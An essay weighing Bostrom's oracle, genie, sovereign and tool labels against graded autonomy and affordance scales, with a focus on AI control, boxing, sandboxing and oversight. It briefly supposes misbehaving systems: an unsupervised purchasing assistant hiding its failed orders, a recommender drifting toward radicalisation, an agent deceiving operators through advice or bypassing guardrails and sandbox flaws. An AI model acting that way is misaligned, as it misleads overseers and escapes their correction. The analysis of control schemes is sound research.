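# Autonomy levels and affordance dimensions as replacements for the labels oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

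## The four system types and the case for grading systems instead

Autonomy levels rank a machine by how far it operates without human involvement. Engineers have used them since the 1970s, first for undersea vehicles and later for cars. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have drawn up versions for AI agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out tasks over many steps. Affordance dimensions complement these levels by grading how much of the world a system can reach. An affordance is something that a system's tools, interface and surroundings let it do, such as send an email or move money.

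Autonomy levels and affordance dimensions grade advanced AI systems, whereas an older approach sorts them into kinds. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguished oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. The question is whether grades could serve the same purpose as those four labels, and do so better.

### Bostrom's four types

An oracle only answers questions. According to *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle is the pocket calculator. The obvious example today is a chatbot with no access to other software. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A coding agent fits this description if someone asks it to fix a bug and it edits the files, runs the tests and stops.

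A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world for broad, long-range aims. Present-day examples fit only loosely. An automated trading system buys and sells all day under a standing instruction, but its aim is narrow. The name sounds grand, but Grace pointed out that an AI with an office job would also count, and that you would too if you were artificial. A tool is a system that people use like ordinary software, not one built to pursue goals as an agent does. A route planner scores possible routes and displays the best one, but does nothing to make the driver take it.

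Bostrom meant the names to mark different approaches to the control problem, which is how to keep a system more capable than its makers from acting against their interests. He argued that the types differ in which safeguards apply to them rather than in ultimate capability, because a strong enough system of any type could more or less emulate the others. His comparison focuses largely on two safeguards. Boxing cuts a system off from the world except through a narrow channel. Domesticity gives it aims so limited in scope that it has little reason to interfere with anything else. Both apply fully to an oracle, whose controllers can also restrict it to yes-or-no answers, or put the same question to several oracles and compare their answers. Both apply only in part to a genie, since it has to act on the world to obey, and it needs a better grasp of what people mean than an oracle does. Neither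 applies to a sovereign, and its makers have to get its aims right the first time. Boxing might work on a tool, but Bostrom doubted that powerful tools would remain tools, because they would have to run strong internal searches for plans, and agent-like behaviour could emerge from those searches in a system whose designers had taken no precautions against it.

A quick reading of this suggests a ranking with oracles as the safest and sovereigns as the most dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, an earlier report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, likewise started by calling genies and sovereigns "obviously dangerous" and oracles "more benign", but then questioned whether oracles really are more benign.

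Bostrom did not think the ranking was obvious either. An oracle or a genie gives its operator great power, perhaps enough for a decisive advantage over everyone else, and offers little protection against a foolish request. A sovereign takes no further orders once it is running, so no operator can hijack it, and its makers may be able to build in precautions against foolish use. But creating any strong agent is dangerous if its goals fail to match ours, even if those goals look tame. Someone who mainly fears the operator can therefore rank the types differently from someone who mainly fears the machine, even if they agree on all the facts. I think this is the chapter's most important point for the present question, because it means that "how safe is this type?" was always several questions.

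### Types, ranks and dimensions

Calling a system an oracle assigns it to a type but does not rank it above or below a genie.

The levels are ranks. Level 4 is above level 3, but the numbers don't measure how far apart the levels are. The step from 4 to 5 may be far larger than the step from 3 to 4, so it makes no sense to average levels or to call level 4 twice level 2.

Grading a system on several dimensions gives it a profile of separate grades rather than a single rank. Profiles are only partially ordered. If systems A and B have profiles (a₁, …, aₙ) and (b₁, …, bₙ), A ranks at or above B overall only if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ on every dimension i. Suppose that A works for days without consulting anyone but cannot affect anything outside a test environment, while B asks for approval at every step but has the passwords to a hospital's records. A is higher on autonomy and B on reach, so neither is higher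 overall until somebody decides how to weigh the two dimensions. Profiles are also harder to remember than Bostrom's four labels, since four dimensions with five grades each allow 5⁴ = 625 profiles.

The classic rank scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), in which the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied how people might remotely control undersea vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. Their scale has ten levels; the first four below follow the wording in a presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems.

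1. The human performs the entire task.
2. The computer offers options.
3. The computer offers options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human chooses whether to perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and leaves the human time to stop it before performing it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then reports to the human.
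8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the human should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report.

Different things change at different points on this scale. From level 1 to level 4, the computer takes over narrowing the options. From 4 to 6, the human goes from performing the action to approving it, and then to only being able to object. From 7 to 9, the only change is who hears about the action afterwards. Two systems that wait for approval are both at level 5, even if one explains its proposals in full and the other gives the human no information to judge them by.

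Sheridan helped move the field beyond a single scale of automation levels. In 2000, he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and executing), and a machine can be highly automated at one stage and barely at another. Ben Shneiderman (2020), in an article posted by the STS Roundtable, reports Sheridan's remark that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman himself objects that a one-dimensional scale can represent only cases in which more automation comes with less human control, so it cannot represent a design that offers a lot of both.

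The most widely known autonomy levels are those for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, defines six: no automation (level 0), driver assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation and full automation (level 5). The levels depend partly on how much of the driving the car does and partly on who must act when something goes wrong. At level 2, according to the guide *Level of Driving Automation*, the system handles both steering and speed while the driver supervises and takes over immediately when necessary. At level 3, the system does all of the driving while it is switched on, but the person in the seat is a "fallback-ready user" who has to take the wheel when the system requests it. At level 4, the system brings the car to safety without relying on that person. Levels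 3 and 4 can thus involve exactly the same driving on an uneventful trip.

Every feature also has an operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where the feature is designed to function, such as only on motorways or only in dry weather. Level 5 has no such limits beyond those of a competent human driver. A slow shuttle on a university campus and a lorry on a motorway can both be at level 4, but how much damage each could do depends on its domain, speed and weight rather than its level.

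Two other choices by SAE are relevant to AI. The level belongs to the feature in use and not to the vehicle, so one car can operate at several levels in a day. The level also depends on the roles that the design assigns, whether or not people perform them. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. This makes levels easy to assign from a specification, but a level 2 car has the same grade whether its driver is attentive or asleep, so the grade can't be used to identify the more dangerous case.

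### The argument for replacement

The case for grading AI systems in place of naming their type can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Labels for AI systems are useful if they inform us about safety.
2. Real systems straddle the labels.
3. The safety differences between the types come from underlying properties that vary by degree.

So we should grade those properties.

Most of the people who built graded schemes were not arguing that grades should replace the four types. Sheridan and Verplank were thinking about submersibles, and SAE wanted manufacturers to describe their features consistently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, compares several recent autonomy scales for AI, which cover how to evaluate agents, what risks go with each level and how involved a user should be. One of them, published by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues in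 2023, has a level called "AI as a tool", but there the word means that a human fully controls the task and hands over the dull parts. It doesn't imply anything about whether the system pursues goals, so a system at that level need not be a tool in Bostrom's sense.

The author who comes closest to proposing a replacement is Grace. In the same 2014 summary she placed the four types on two axes. One was goal-directedness, the extent to which a system acts on a set of preferences instead of reacting to stimuli or following rules regardless of consequences. The other was oversight, the degree to which humans have a continuing say in what it does. She admitted that the types did not fit neatly. Tools ended up in two places, because she could imagine an "autonomous tool", for instance a program that reads scientific papers all day and turns out popular books without trying to bring anything about.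 Oracles came out as a kind of tool, or as a kind of genie if they were agents under tight constraint. Still, Grace offered the axes as a way of understanding the types, and she went on using the names. (One reader in the discussion would have preferred to speak of levels of executive power, which is nearer to what later writers did.)

More recently, *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) proposes a quantity named after the genie, the "genie coefficient", which measures how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. The genie in question is the wish-granter of folklore, and the paper does not discuss Bostrom's typology.

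Premise 1 needs some content before anyone can test it, since "safety" covers a great deal. Four questions take in most of what people want to know when they compare systems:

- How much harm is possible, and can it be undone?
- Can a person stop the system in time?
- What is the system trying to do?
- Who gains power through it?

All four questions already figure in Bostrom's chapter. Boxing is a way to limit possible harm. A genie that previews its effects gives its user a chance to stop it. The worry about tools is what their internal searches would aim at, and the worry about oracles is largely about their owners. Labels also have uses that premise 1 leaves out, such as giving people a short way to refer to systems in conversation. But Bostrom introduced these labels to compare approaches to control, so it seems fair to judge them, and any rival, by how well they help with the four questions.

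Ordinary chatbots support premise 2. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles four systems by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Two of them are language models. ChatGPT 3.5, as a stand-alone chat program, is close to a pure oracle. The other is Claude Sonnet 3.5 with tools. A person talks to it in the same way and may get only text back, but it may have run a program or changed a file before answering. If the same model answers a history question and later reorganises a folder, it could be called an oracle that sometimes acts or a genie that mostly chats. Which files it could have changed matters, but I doubt that the choice of label does.

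*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes the same mixture more formally. Its "oracle" is the black box of computing theory, which receives a query from a program and returns a response. Such an oracle is agentic if it has autonomous goal-directed control, access to an environment, or both. Autonomous control lets it break a goal into parts, put intermediate queries to itself, revise its plan and determine when to stop. Environment access lets it inspect the state of the environment, take an action, check the outcome and repeat. The caller sees a response either way, so an agentic oracle with environment access only answers questions if judged by its interface. But its behavior before the answer arrives makes it a genie, and Bostrom's phrase "does nothing but" rules it out as an oracle.

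Raters have trouble classifying even simpler machines. A commenter on Grace's post called satellite-navigation assistants genies and self-driving cars sovereigns. But a navigation assistant only gives directions, which makes it an oracle or a tool, and a robotaxi accepts a destination, drives there and waits for the next passenger, as a genie does. The labels invite such mistakes because they rest on different criteria, so they will overlap however well anyone defines them. "Oracle" describes a system's output, "tool" describes how it works inside, and the border between genie and sovereign, which Bostrom himself thought a fine one, depends on how broad a command can be before it becomes a mandate.

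The case for grading systems depends on premise 3, for which no evidence has yet been given. Straddling alone would not be enough, since dusk does not abolish the difference between day and night. Several writers assume something like premise 3. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) analyses agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and holds that each is a matter of degree. It notes that a system with more affordances makes more choices, and more complex ones. That is a reason to think the properties come in degrees, but it does not establish that they alone account for the safety differences between an oracle and a sovereign. Affordances are easier to grade because one can list what a system is able to touch, though even a pure oracle has some influence through its answers. Goal-directedness is harder, because a defender of the labels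 can reply that a system either is or is not pursuing an end of its own, and that a scale would blur the one distinction we most need.

The conclusion also goes slightly beyond the premises. If all three premises are true, grades would capture something the names miss, but it doesn't follow that anyone can assign the grades reliably or that we should stop using the names. A combined description, such as "genie, with write access to the production database", may turn out to be better than either part alone.

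A grading scheme therefore has little advantage unless raters who look at the same system agree on its grade. The navigation assistant example suggests that Bostrom's types do poorly here. SAE's levels should do better because they depend on roles that a manufacturer has to specify. But AI developers often don't specify these roles, and the same agent may ask one user for permission at every step and another only once, depending on a setting.

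Grading also requires someone to revise the grade when the tools or the users change. This takes little extra work under SAE, which attaches the level to whichever feature is engaged, but it takes deliberate work with a language model. Suppose that a company connects its support chatbot to the refund system. The model itself hasn't changed, but a wrong answer that used to waste the customer's time can now cost the company money, so the old grade no longer describes the system. The same is true if the company graded an agent for use by its own engineers, who knew when to interrupt it, and then opens it to the public.

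## Autonomy as what the system does by itself

Raters can grade an agent's autonomy by what the agent does or by what it leaves to the person. Two prominent scales use the first approach. Google DeepMind's levels depend on the part an AI plays in a task. The levels from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, depend on how much of its own program the AI controls.

### The DeepMind grid and its autonomy levels

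*Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), sets out to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper first appeared online in 2023 and was revised in September 2025. Morris and colleagues wanted stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint, and they used SAE's driving levels as a precedent.

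Most of the paper concerns capability, which it grades on a grid of performance and generality. For performance, Level 0 means no AI, and Emerging means about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. Competent, Expert and Exceptional require the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Superhuman means better than everyone. The comparison is with people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. For generality, a system is either narrow or general. (*Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought two values were too few and proposed five.) A general system earns a performance level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. The authors did not specify what share counts as "most", and they left it to others to build a benchmark.

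Autonomy has its own six-level scale. For each level, the table lists examples, the capability likely to "unlock" it, and some risks it introduces. ASI, in the last row, stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning Superhuman performance in a general system.

| Autonomy level (Morris and colleagues) | Examples | Capability likely to unlock it | Risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI: the human does everything | Sketching on paper | None | None beyond the status quo |
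| 1. Tool: the human controls the task and automates dull parts | Grammar checker, search engine | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant: the AI has a substantive role, but only when a human invokes it | Summarising documents; a recommender system that supplies most of someone's entertainment | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
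| 3. Collaborator: human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training against a chess AI; socialising with AI personalities | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided relationships with humanlike systems, rapid societal change |
| 4. Expert: the AI drives, and the human guides it or does subtasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI | Mass labour displacement, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
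| 5. Agent: fully autonomous AI | Autonomous personal assistant ("not yet unlocked") | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

A narrow system tends to need a higher performance level than a general one to unlock the same autonomy, because general systems perform unevenly across tasks. A general system rated only Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at the task someone wants to give it.

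Some of the examples fit their levels badly. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, does nothing until a researcher supplies a protein's sequence, and then it returns a predicted shape. That is how a consultant behaves, yet protein folding is the example for level 4. It presumably seems to belong there because of the quality of the predictions, but the performance scale already covers quality. If raters follow the examples instead of the definitions, their autonomy grades will partly reflect capability.

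Morris and colleagues would probably object to having their scale treated as a measure of what the system does by itself. They contrast it with Sheridan's work, which they call computer-centric, and present their levels as styles of interaction between people and AI. That description fits levels 1 to 4. But every level is named for the AI's role, and level 5 is defined simply as "fully autonomous AI", with no role for a person.

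### Unlocking a level without determining it

The paper's most useful idea is that greater capability makes more autonomy levels possible, and designers and users then choose among them. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people will want cars with no automation for driving lessons and tests, for fun, and for conditions in which the sensors can't be trusted. Similarly, the owner of a model that could run a project alone may prefer to consult it one question at a time. Benchmark scores therefore don't show a system's autonomy level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also treat autonomy as a design decision in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

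*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a review procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers give each system two grades, one for what it can do (C1 to C5) and one for what it may do (A1 to A5). They assess capability first, which sets the highest permission level available. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they consider lower ones. A project that is too risky even at A1, the lowest level, where the agent acts only when a person calls it, needs a redesign. In the paper's worked case, a data engineering agent scored high on capability and received a deliberately lower permission level.

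It is less clear whether capability sets an upper limit on autonomy. Morris and colleagues use "unlock" to mean the capability at which people can successfully deploy and adopt an arrangement, but somebody can try the arrangement long before that. A firm can give a mediocre model the company email account and leave it unsupervised for a weekend, and a thermostat runs a heating system for years without any reasoning. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, although their table caps a C1 system at A1. Capability limits how much autonomy it is sensible to grant, but people can grant more. A system with more autonomy than its ability warrants is prone to accidents. An inspector needs both the capability and autonomy grades to detect this mismatch, plus some idea of how much could go wrong.

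### Testing the risk column

The table first lists misalignment as a risk at level 5, but the recommender system at level 2 can already be misaligned. Suppose its developers train it to maximise viewing time, and it learns that ever more extreme videos keep people watching. The viewers don't want to be radicalised, and the platform's owners may not want that either. The system has optimised a proxy for what people wanted instead of what they wanted, which is an ordinary case of misalignment. The table does include the results at level 2, but as "radicalization" and "targeted manipulation".

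One defence is that the recommender is doing what its owner asked, so any fault lies with the owner. That covers deliberate manipulation, but it covers radicalisation much less well unless the owner asked for it. A better defence is that the column gives only examples of risks, and that misalignment becomes grave at level 5 because nobody is there to correct it. This is plausible, but elsewhere the authors connect the gravest risks to capability. They expect extreme risks to emerge mostly at Exceptional AGI and ASI, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal. Such deception doesn't require level 5 autonomy, since a level 2 consultant could deceive its operators through its advice and they would carry out the harmful steps themselves.

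Concentration of power is even less tied to level 5. Morris and colleagues note that the first nation to achieve ASI may gain a substantial military and geopolitical advantage. It could gain much of that advantage from a system that only answers questions about weapons design and enemy codes. Bostrom has the same worry about the owner of an oracle, which is a consultant on the DeepMind scale.

The autonomy level tells a rater most about whether a person can stop the system in time, since someone who has to invoke an AI at each step has regular chances to stop. It tells a rater much less about how much harm the system could do or who gains power, unless the rater adds the capability grade. The paper recommends using the level and the grade together, and based on these examples, the risk column shouldn't be read any other way.

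### Alignment in the definition of level 5

The definition of level 5 is also circular. Morris and colleagues write that it implies an AI that "can act in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and knows when to consult humans. Suppose that a company lets a capable assistant run its purchasing unsupervised, and the assistant begins to hide its failed orders from the accounts department. If alignment is part of the definition, the assistant is not at level 5. It isn't at level 4 either, since no human is guiding it. So the kind of system that is most important to identify for safety has no grade. The table would then also contradict itself, because it lists misalignment as a risk of level 5, where no misaligned system could be.

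Just before this, the authors say that levels 3 to 5 may only work well if the system has certain abilities, such as learning when to ask for help. They probably meant that alignment is likewise a condition for level 5 to go well, and that misalignment is the risk that a deployment doesn't meet the condition. This reading removes the contradiction, but then a regulator who sees "level 5" on a form learns only that nobody is supervising the system. On the stricter reading, the regulator would also learn that the system is aligned, but the rater would have had to establish that by other means before assigning the grade.

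Other scales have the same feature in a milder form. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, run shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) and manage files. It places them at only L2 on a scale by Mirsky that runs from L0 to L5. To reach L3, an agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human, which these agents can't do reliably. Good judgement therefore raises an agent's level on Mirsky's scale. An agent without it stays at L2 even when it runs unattended, so it would be a mistake to treat a low level as reassuring.

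### How much of the program the model controls

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, avoid such judgements by grading the structure of the software. An agent is usually a language model inside an ordinary program, and the question is how much of that program's behaviour depends on the model's output. An email assistant could sit on any of their five rungs:

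- **Simple processor.** The model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The model summarises an email and the program prints the summary.
- **Router.** The model picks between paths that the developer wrote. If it labels an email urgent, the program sends an alert, and otherwise it files the email away.
- **Tool call.** The model picks a function and fills in the details, such as the date and guest list for a calendar invitation.
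- **Multi-step agent.** The model determines after each step whether to continue and what to do next, with functions that the developer supplied. It might search old messages, draft a reply, check the calendar and then revise the draft.
- **Fully autonomous agent.** The model writes new code and the program runs it. Asked to tidy the inbox, it might write a script that merges or deletes thousands of messages, which no developer had given it a function for.

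The human's share of control shrinks as the levels rise. Developers still determine how each function works in a router, but only which functions exist in a multi-step agent. At the top level, the paper lists the system alone as in control. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an earlier version by the same team, still credited the developer with defining in broad terms what the system can do.

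The team adapted the ladder from Hugging Face's own announcement of smolagents, a software library. *Agents, agents, better agents…*, a post on a University of Gothenburg blog, quotes the original table and the library's slogan, which promises simple agents that "write actions in code". This origin is slightly awkward because writing and running code puts an agent on the top rung of the later scale.

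Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows as people give up control. At the lower levels, an inaccurate model may only print a false statement or select the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, one error leads to another. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the top level, the agent writes its own code, so it can create security breaches that developers did not foresee and may build a process that bypasses a guardrail. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should stop short of full autonomy, even with AGI.

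Their evidence is an analysis of values and includes no measured accident rates. They collected claims about agents from products, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values such as privacy and accuracy. They judge that rising autonomy amplifies the risks to nine of these values and brings both benefit and risk to the other five, which include efficiency and assistance. Those benefits are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. This is good evidence for keeping humans in charge of irreversible decisions, but it gives little support to the ladder of autonomy levels, because a computer that only displays a warning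 corresponds to the bottom rung.

### Does writing code make an agent dangerous?

The danger of code depends on what the code can reach. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes three tiers of access for coding agents. In the first, an agent can only read. In the second, it can edit and test inside a sandbox, an isolated workspace. In the third, it has network access, passwords and commands that delete files or publish software. An agent that writes code in a sandbox is already at the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but the worst it can normally do is damage a disposable copy. A tool-call system whose only function is to make a bank transfer, with the model choosing the payee and amount, is two levels lower but could empty the account. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention an agent that could drain a bank account, and it would not need to write code to do so.

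Reversibility causes the same trouble. A coding agent's changes to a version-controlled project are easy to undo, as Zheng and colleagues point out, but commands to an industrial chemical process are not. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore uses separate scales for autonomy, meaning how a workflow divides control, review and responsibility between human and agent, and agency, meaning how far the available actions reach. Reversibility belongs on the agency scale, because a human's approval doesn't make a deleted database easier to restore.

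Mitchell and colleagues offer a possible answer in their introduction, where they define fully autonomous systems as able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A well-sandboxed agent might then fall below the top level. But they leave this qualification out of their table, where creating and running new code is enough. The qualification would also bring back a difficulty like DeepMind's. Before assigning the top level, a rater would have to find out whether the constraints hold, which is much of what people want to learn from a safety grade.

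Their better answer is that letting an agent write code makes its possible harms harder to assess beforehand. A developer who supplies five functions can consider what harm each could do, alone or together with the others, but nobody can do this for code that doesn't exist yet. Safety then depends on the sandbox around the agent, including any flaws that the agent might find in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) endorses sandboxing but notes that it doesn't suit applications that must act directly in the world. It adds that having a human in the loop is often impractical, for example when decisions come too quickly.

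So the top level does carry some information. At that level, a list of tools no longer bounds what the agent can do, so a rater needs to inspect its surroundings. Even this signal is unreliable, since one of the supplied functions may be "run this shell command". A system with that function nominally only calls tools, but it can run almost any code that the machine allows.

### Late-2026 agents on the two scales

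DeepMind researchers rated ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as Emerging AGI as of September 2023, with Competent performance on tasks such as short essays and simple coding. By July 2026, Zheng and colleagues had placed advanced coding agents, which take a goal, plan the work and carry out open-ended workflows, at C4 on their own capability scale. They called it debatable how many systems reach C5. No one can officially place today's models in the DeepMind grid without an agreed benchmark, but an "Emerging" rating would be very hard to defend for the best of them.

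Autonomy is easier to place, since it depends on the arrangement. Applying the definitions to some common systems gives the following:

| System | Level on Morris and colleagues' scale | Rung on Mitchell and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without access to other software | 2, consultant | Simple processor |
| Video recommender | 2, consultant | Simple processor or router |
| Assistant with one payment function, unsupervised | 5, agent, if alignment is not required | Tool call |
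| Coding agent that works out the plan with its user and runs code only after approval | 3, collaborator | Fully autonomous agent |
| The same coding agent working alone towards a goal, with occasional feedback | 4, expert | Fully autonomous agent |

The coding agent moves up DeepMind's scale when its user stops approving each step, but it stays where it is on Mitchell's because the model writes and runs code either way. The payment assistant is at the top of DeepMind's scale because nobody supervises it. It is only in the middle of Mitchell's because the model fills in the details of each payment but doesn't control what the program does next.

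These differences also explain a disagreement about whether fully autonomous agents exist yet. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, uses the term for agents that need no human at all and states that none are in operation yet. By the wording of Mitchell and colleagues' table, a fully autonomous agent is a program whose code comes from the model, and such agents already exist. CodeRefinery's *Scenario III*, a lesson on coding with AI, describes one that writes code, executes commands and modifies files for a user who may never see any of the code.

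Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes engineers who run sessions in the background, divide work among subagents and let some agents approve others, with Claude Code and Codex as the leading examples. He recommends asking what level of autonomy each task deserves and what checks would justify that level. An engineer who follows this advice may use a product as a collaborator in the morning and leave many copies of it working overnight, so the level describes how the product is used rather than the product itself, much as it does with cars.

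## Autonomy as the role left to the user

The same coding agent can collaborate with its user during the day and work unsupervised at night, so a scale can grade the role left to the user instead of the agent's abilities. Feng, McDonald and Zhang do this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. A very capable agent can therefore have a low level of autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action.

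The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is the chatbot's user. If the chatbot passes the question to a specialist medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. The medical agent may ask the chatbot for more details, but it doesn't become the chatbot's user, because it is still responding to the chatbot's request.

| Level | User's role | Controls that the design must include | Examples from June 2025 |
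|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user manages the plan, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent can hand control to each other, and both can see the progress so far | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Ways for the user to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
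| L4 | Approver | Requests for approval before consequential actions, on conditions that the user can adjust | Devin, Manus |
| L5 | Observer | An emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The word "consultant" has nearly opposite meanings on this scale and DeepMind's, and *Defining AI Agents* includes both. At level 2 of DeepMind's scale, by Morris and colleagues, the consultant is the AI, which waits until a human invokes it. Here the consultant is the user, and the agent leads the work and asks for the user's expertise. A form that records an agent's role as "consultant" is therefore ambiguous unless it also names the scale. "Collaborator" also appears on both scales, at level 3 on DeepMind's and L2 here.

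Other schemes have started to adopt the user-role levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents into risk tiers, uses all five levels as its measure of autonomy.

### One research agent at five levels

To show that the level is a separate choice, Feng and colleagues keep everything else about an example agent fixed. Its model can operate a computer through the screen, and its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents. The agent shares the computer with its user, who wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

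**At L1**, the user breaks this request into steps and does most of the work. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request, and offers to complete lines of code once the user starts analysing a dataset. The user decides matters of judgement, such as which sources to trust. The paper recommends this level for people who want to learn the skill themselves, and for work in which mistakes have serious consequences or someone has to be legally accountable.

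**At L2**, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The user then hands the reading and summarising to the agent but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports it and the user lets the agent skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can immediately take over its part of the work.

**At L3**, the agent plans and does most of the research, and the user steers it with comments. If the user asks to see the research questions before any quantitative analysis, the agent rewrites the plan. The agent also asks which literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause the agent or have it redo a step, but may not be able to take over the work.

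**At L4**, the user specifies beforehand when the agent must ask for approval, such as when it reaches a login screen. The agent shows its plan for information only. It chooses datasets itself, and if an analysis tool needs an access key that the user can't provide, it finds a way to work without the tool. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual style with bullet points and waits for the user to accept or reject the proposal. An L3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report, which would have let the user frame the options.

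**At L5**, the agent carries the project from the request to a polished report. When something blocks it, it keeps trying or changes its approach. The user can read the activity logs and shut everything down with a switch, but can't correct individual steps. The paper suggests that the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases. It makes exceptions for closed environments, where the agent's actions have no effect outside, and for work so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

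The agent has the same tools at L1 and L5, so the most damage it could do with them is the same. The levels differ in how many chances the user has to notice a mistake and do something about it.

In the step to L5, the agent stops needing the user and the user loses the ability to steer, though designers could make these changes separately. Many agents never have to ask the user for anything but let the user interrupt at any time, so they don't fit L5 as Feng and colleagues define it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adapts the same five levels, but the human at its L5 monitors the agent and "can intervene". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* lets the L5 user only monitor. Two organisations could therefore both report an agent at "L5, observer" when only one can correct its agent mid-task. Determining whether a person can stop the system in time requires the list of controls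 as well as the level.

### Who sets the level

Usage data complicates the claim that developers choose the level of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default requires users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users of the same product therefore gave up the role of approving each action more often. Anthropic concludes that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

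These figures come from one product that people use mostly for programming, and some of the rise may just be users changing a default that never suited them. The figures are also compatible with a weaker version of the claim, in which design sets the range of autonomy levels and users choose within it. Anthropic's developers chose to offer automatic approval and could have left it out. A rater working from the specification should therefore record the highest level that any available setting allows.

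The level can even change from one item to the next. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes a public-sector system that reads incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. If its classifier is confident enough, the system sends the document without asking anyone, which puts it at L5. Otherwise it refers the document to an expert, which puts it at L4. The designers had considered having an expert check every document, but dropped the check as the classifier improved and misdirected documents became rare enough.

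A further problem comes from letting an AI count as the user. If ten research agents act only on instructions from an eleventh, each of the ten is at L1, since its user directs everything it does. But if a person starts the eleventh on Friday evening and doesn't look at the results until Monday, no human directs anything all weekend. The definition is useful to engineers who need to know how agents will behave towards one another. However, a regulator who takes "L1" to mean that a person is in control would be badly wrong, and should ask instead how far the whole system operates without involvement from its nearest human.

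### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The certifying body would then run private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would go into its metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. If it failed, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

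Certificates would help evaluators decide what to focus on. For an L4 or L5 agent, evaluators might concentrate on long-term planning, and for an L2 or L3 agent, on how it determines when to ask for feedback. Certificates would also help engineers combine agents from different companies. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only L5 agents might barely communicate, making it hard to steer or audit.

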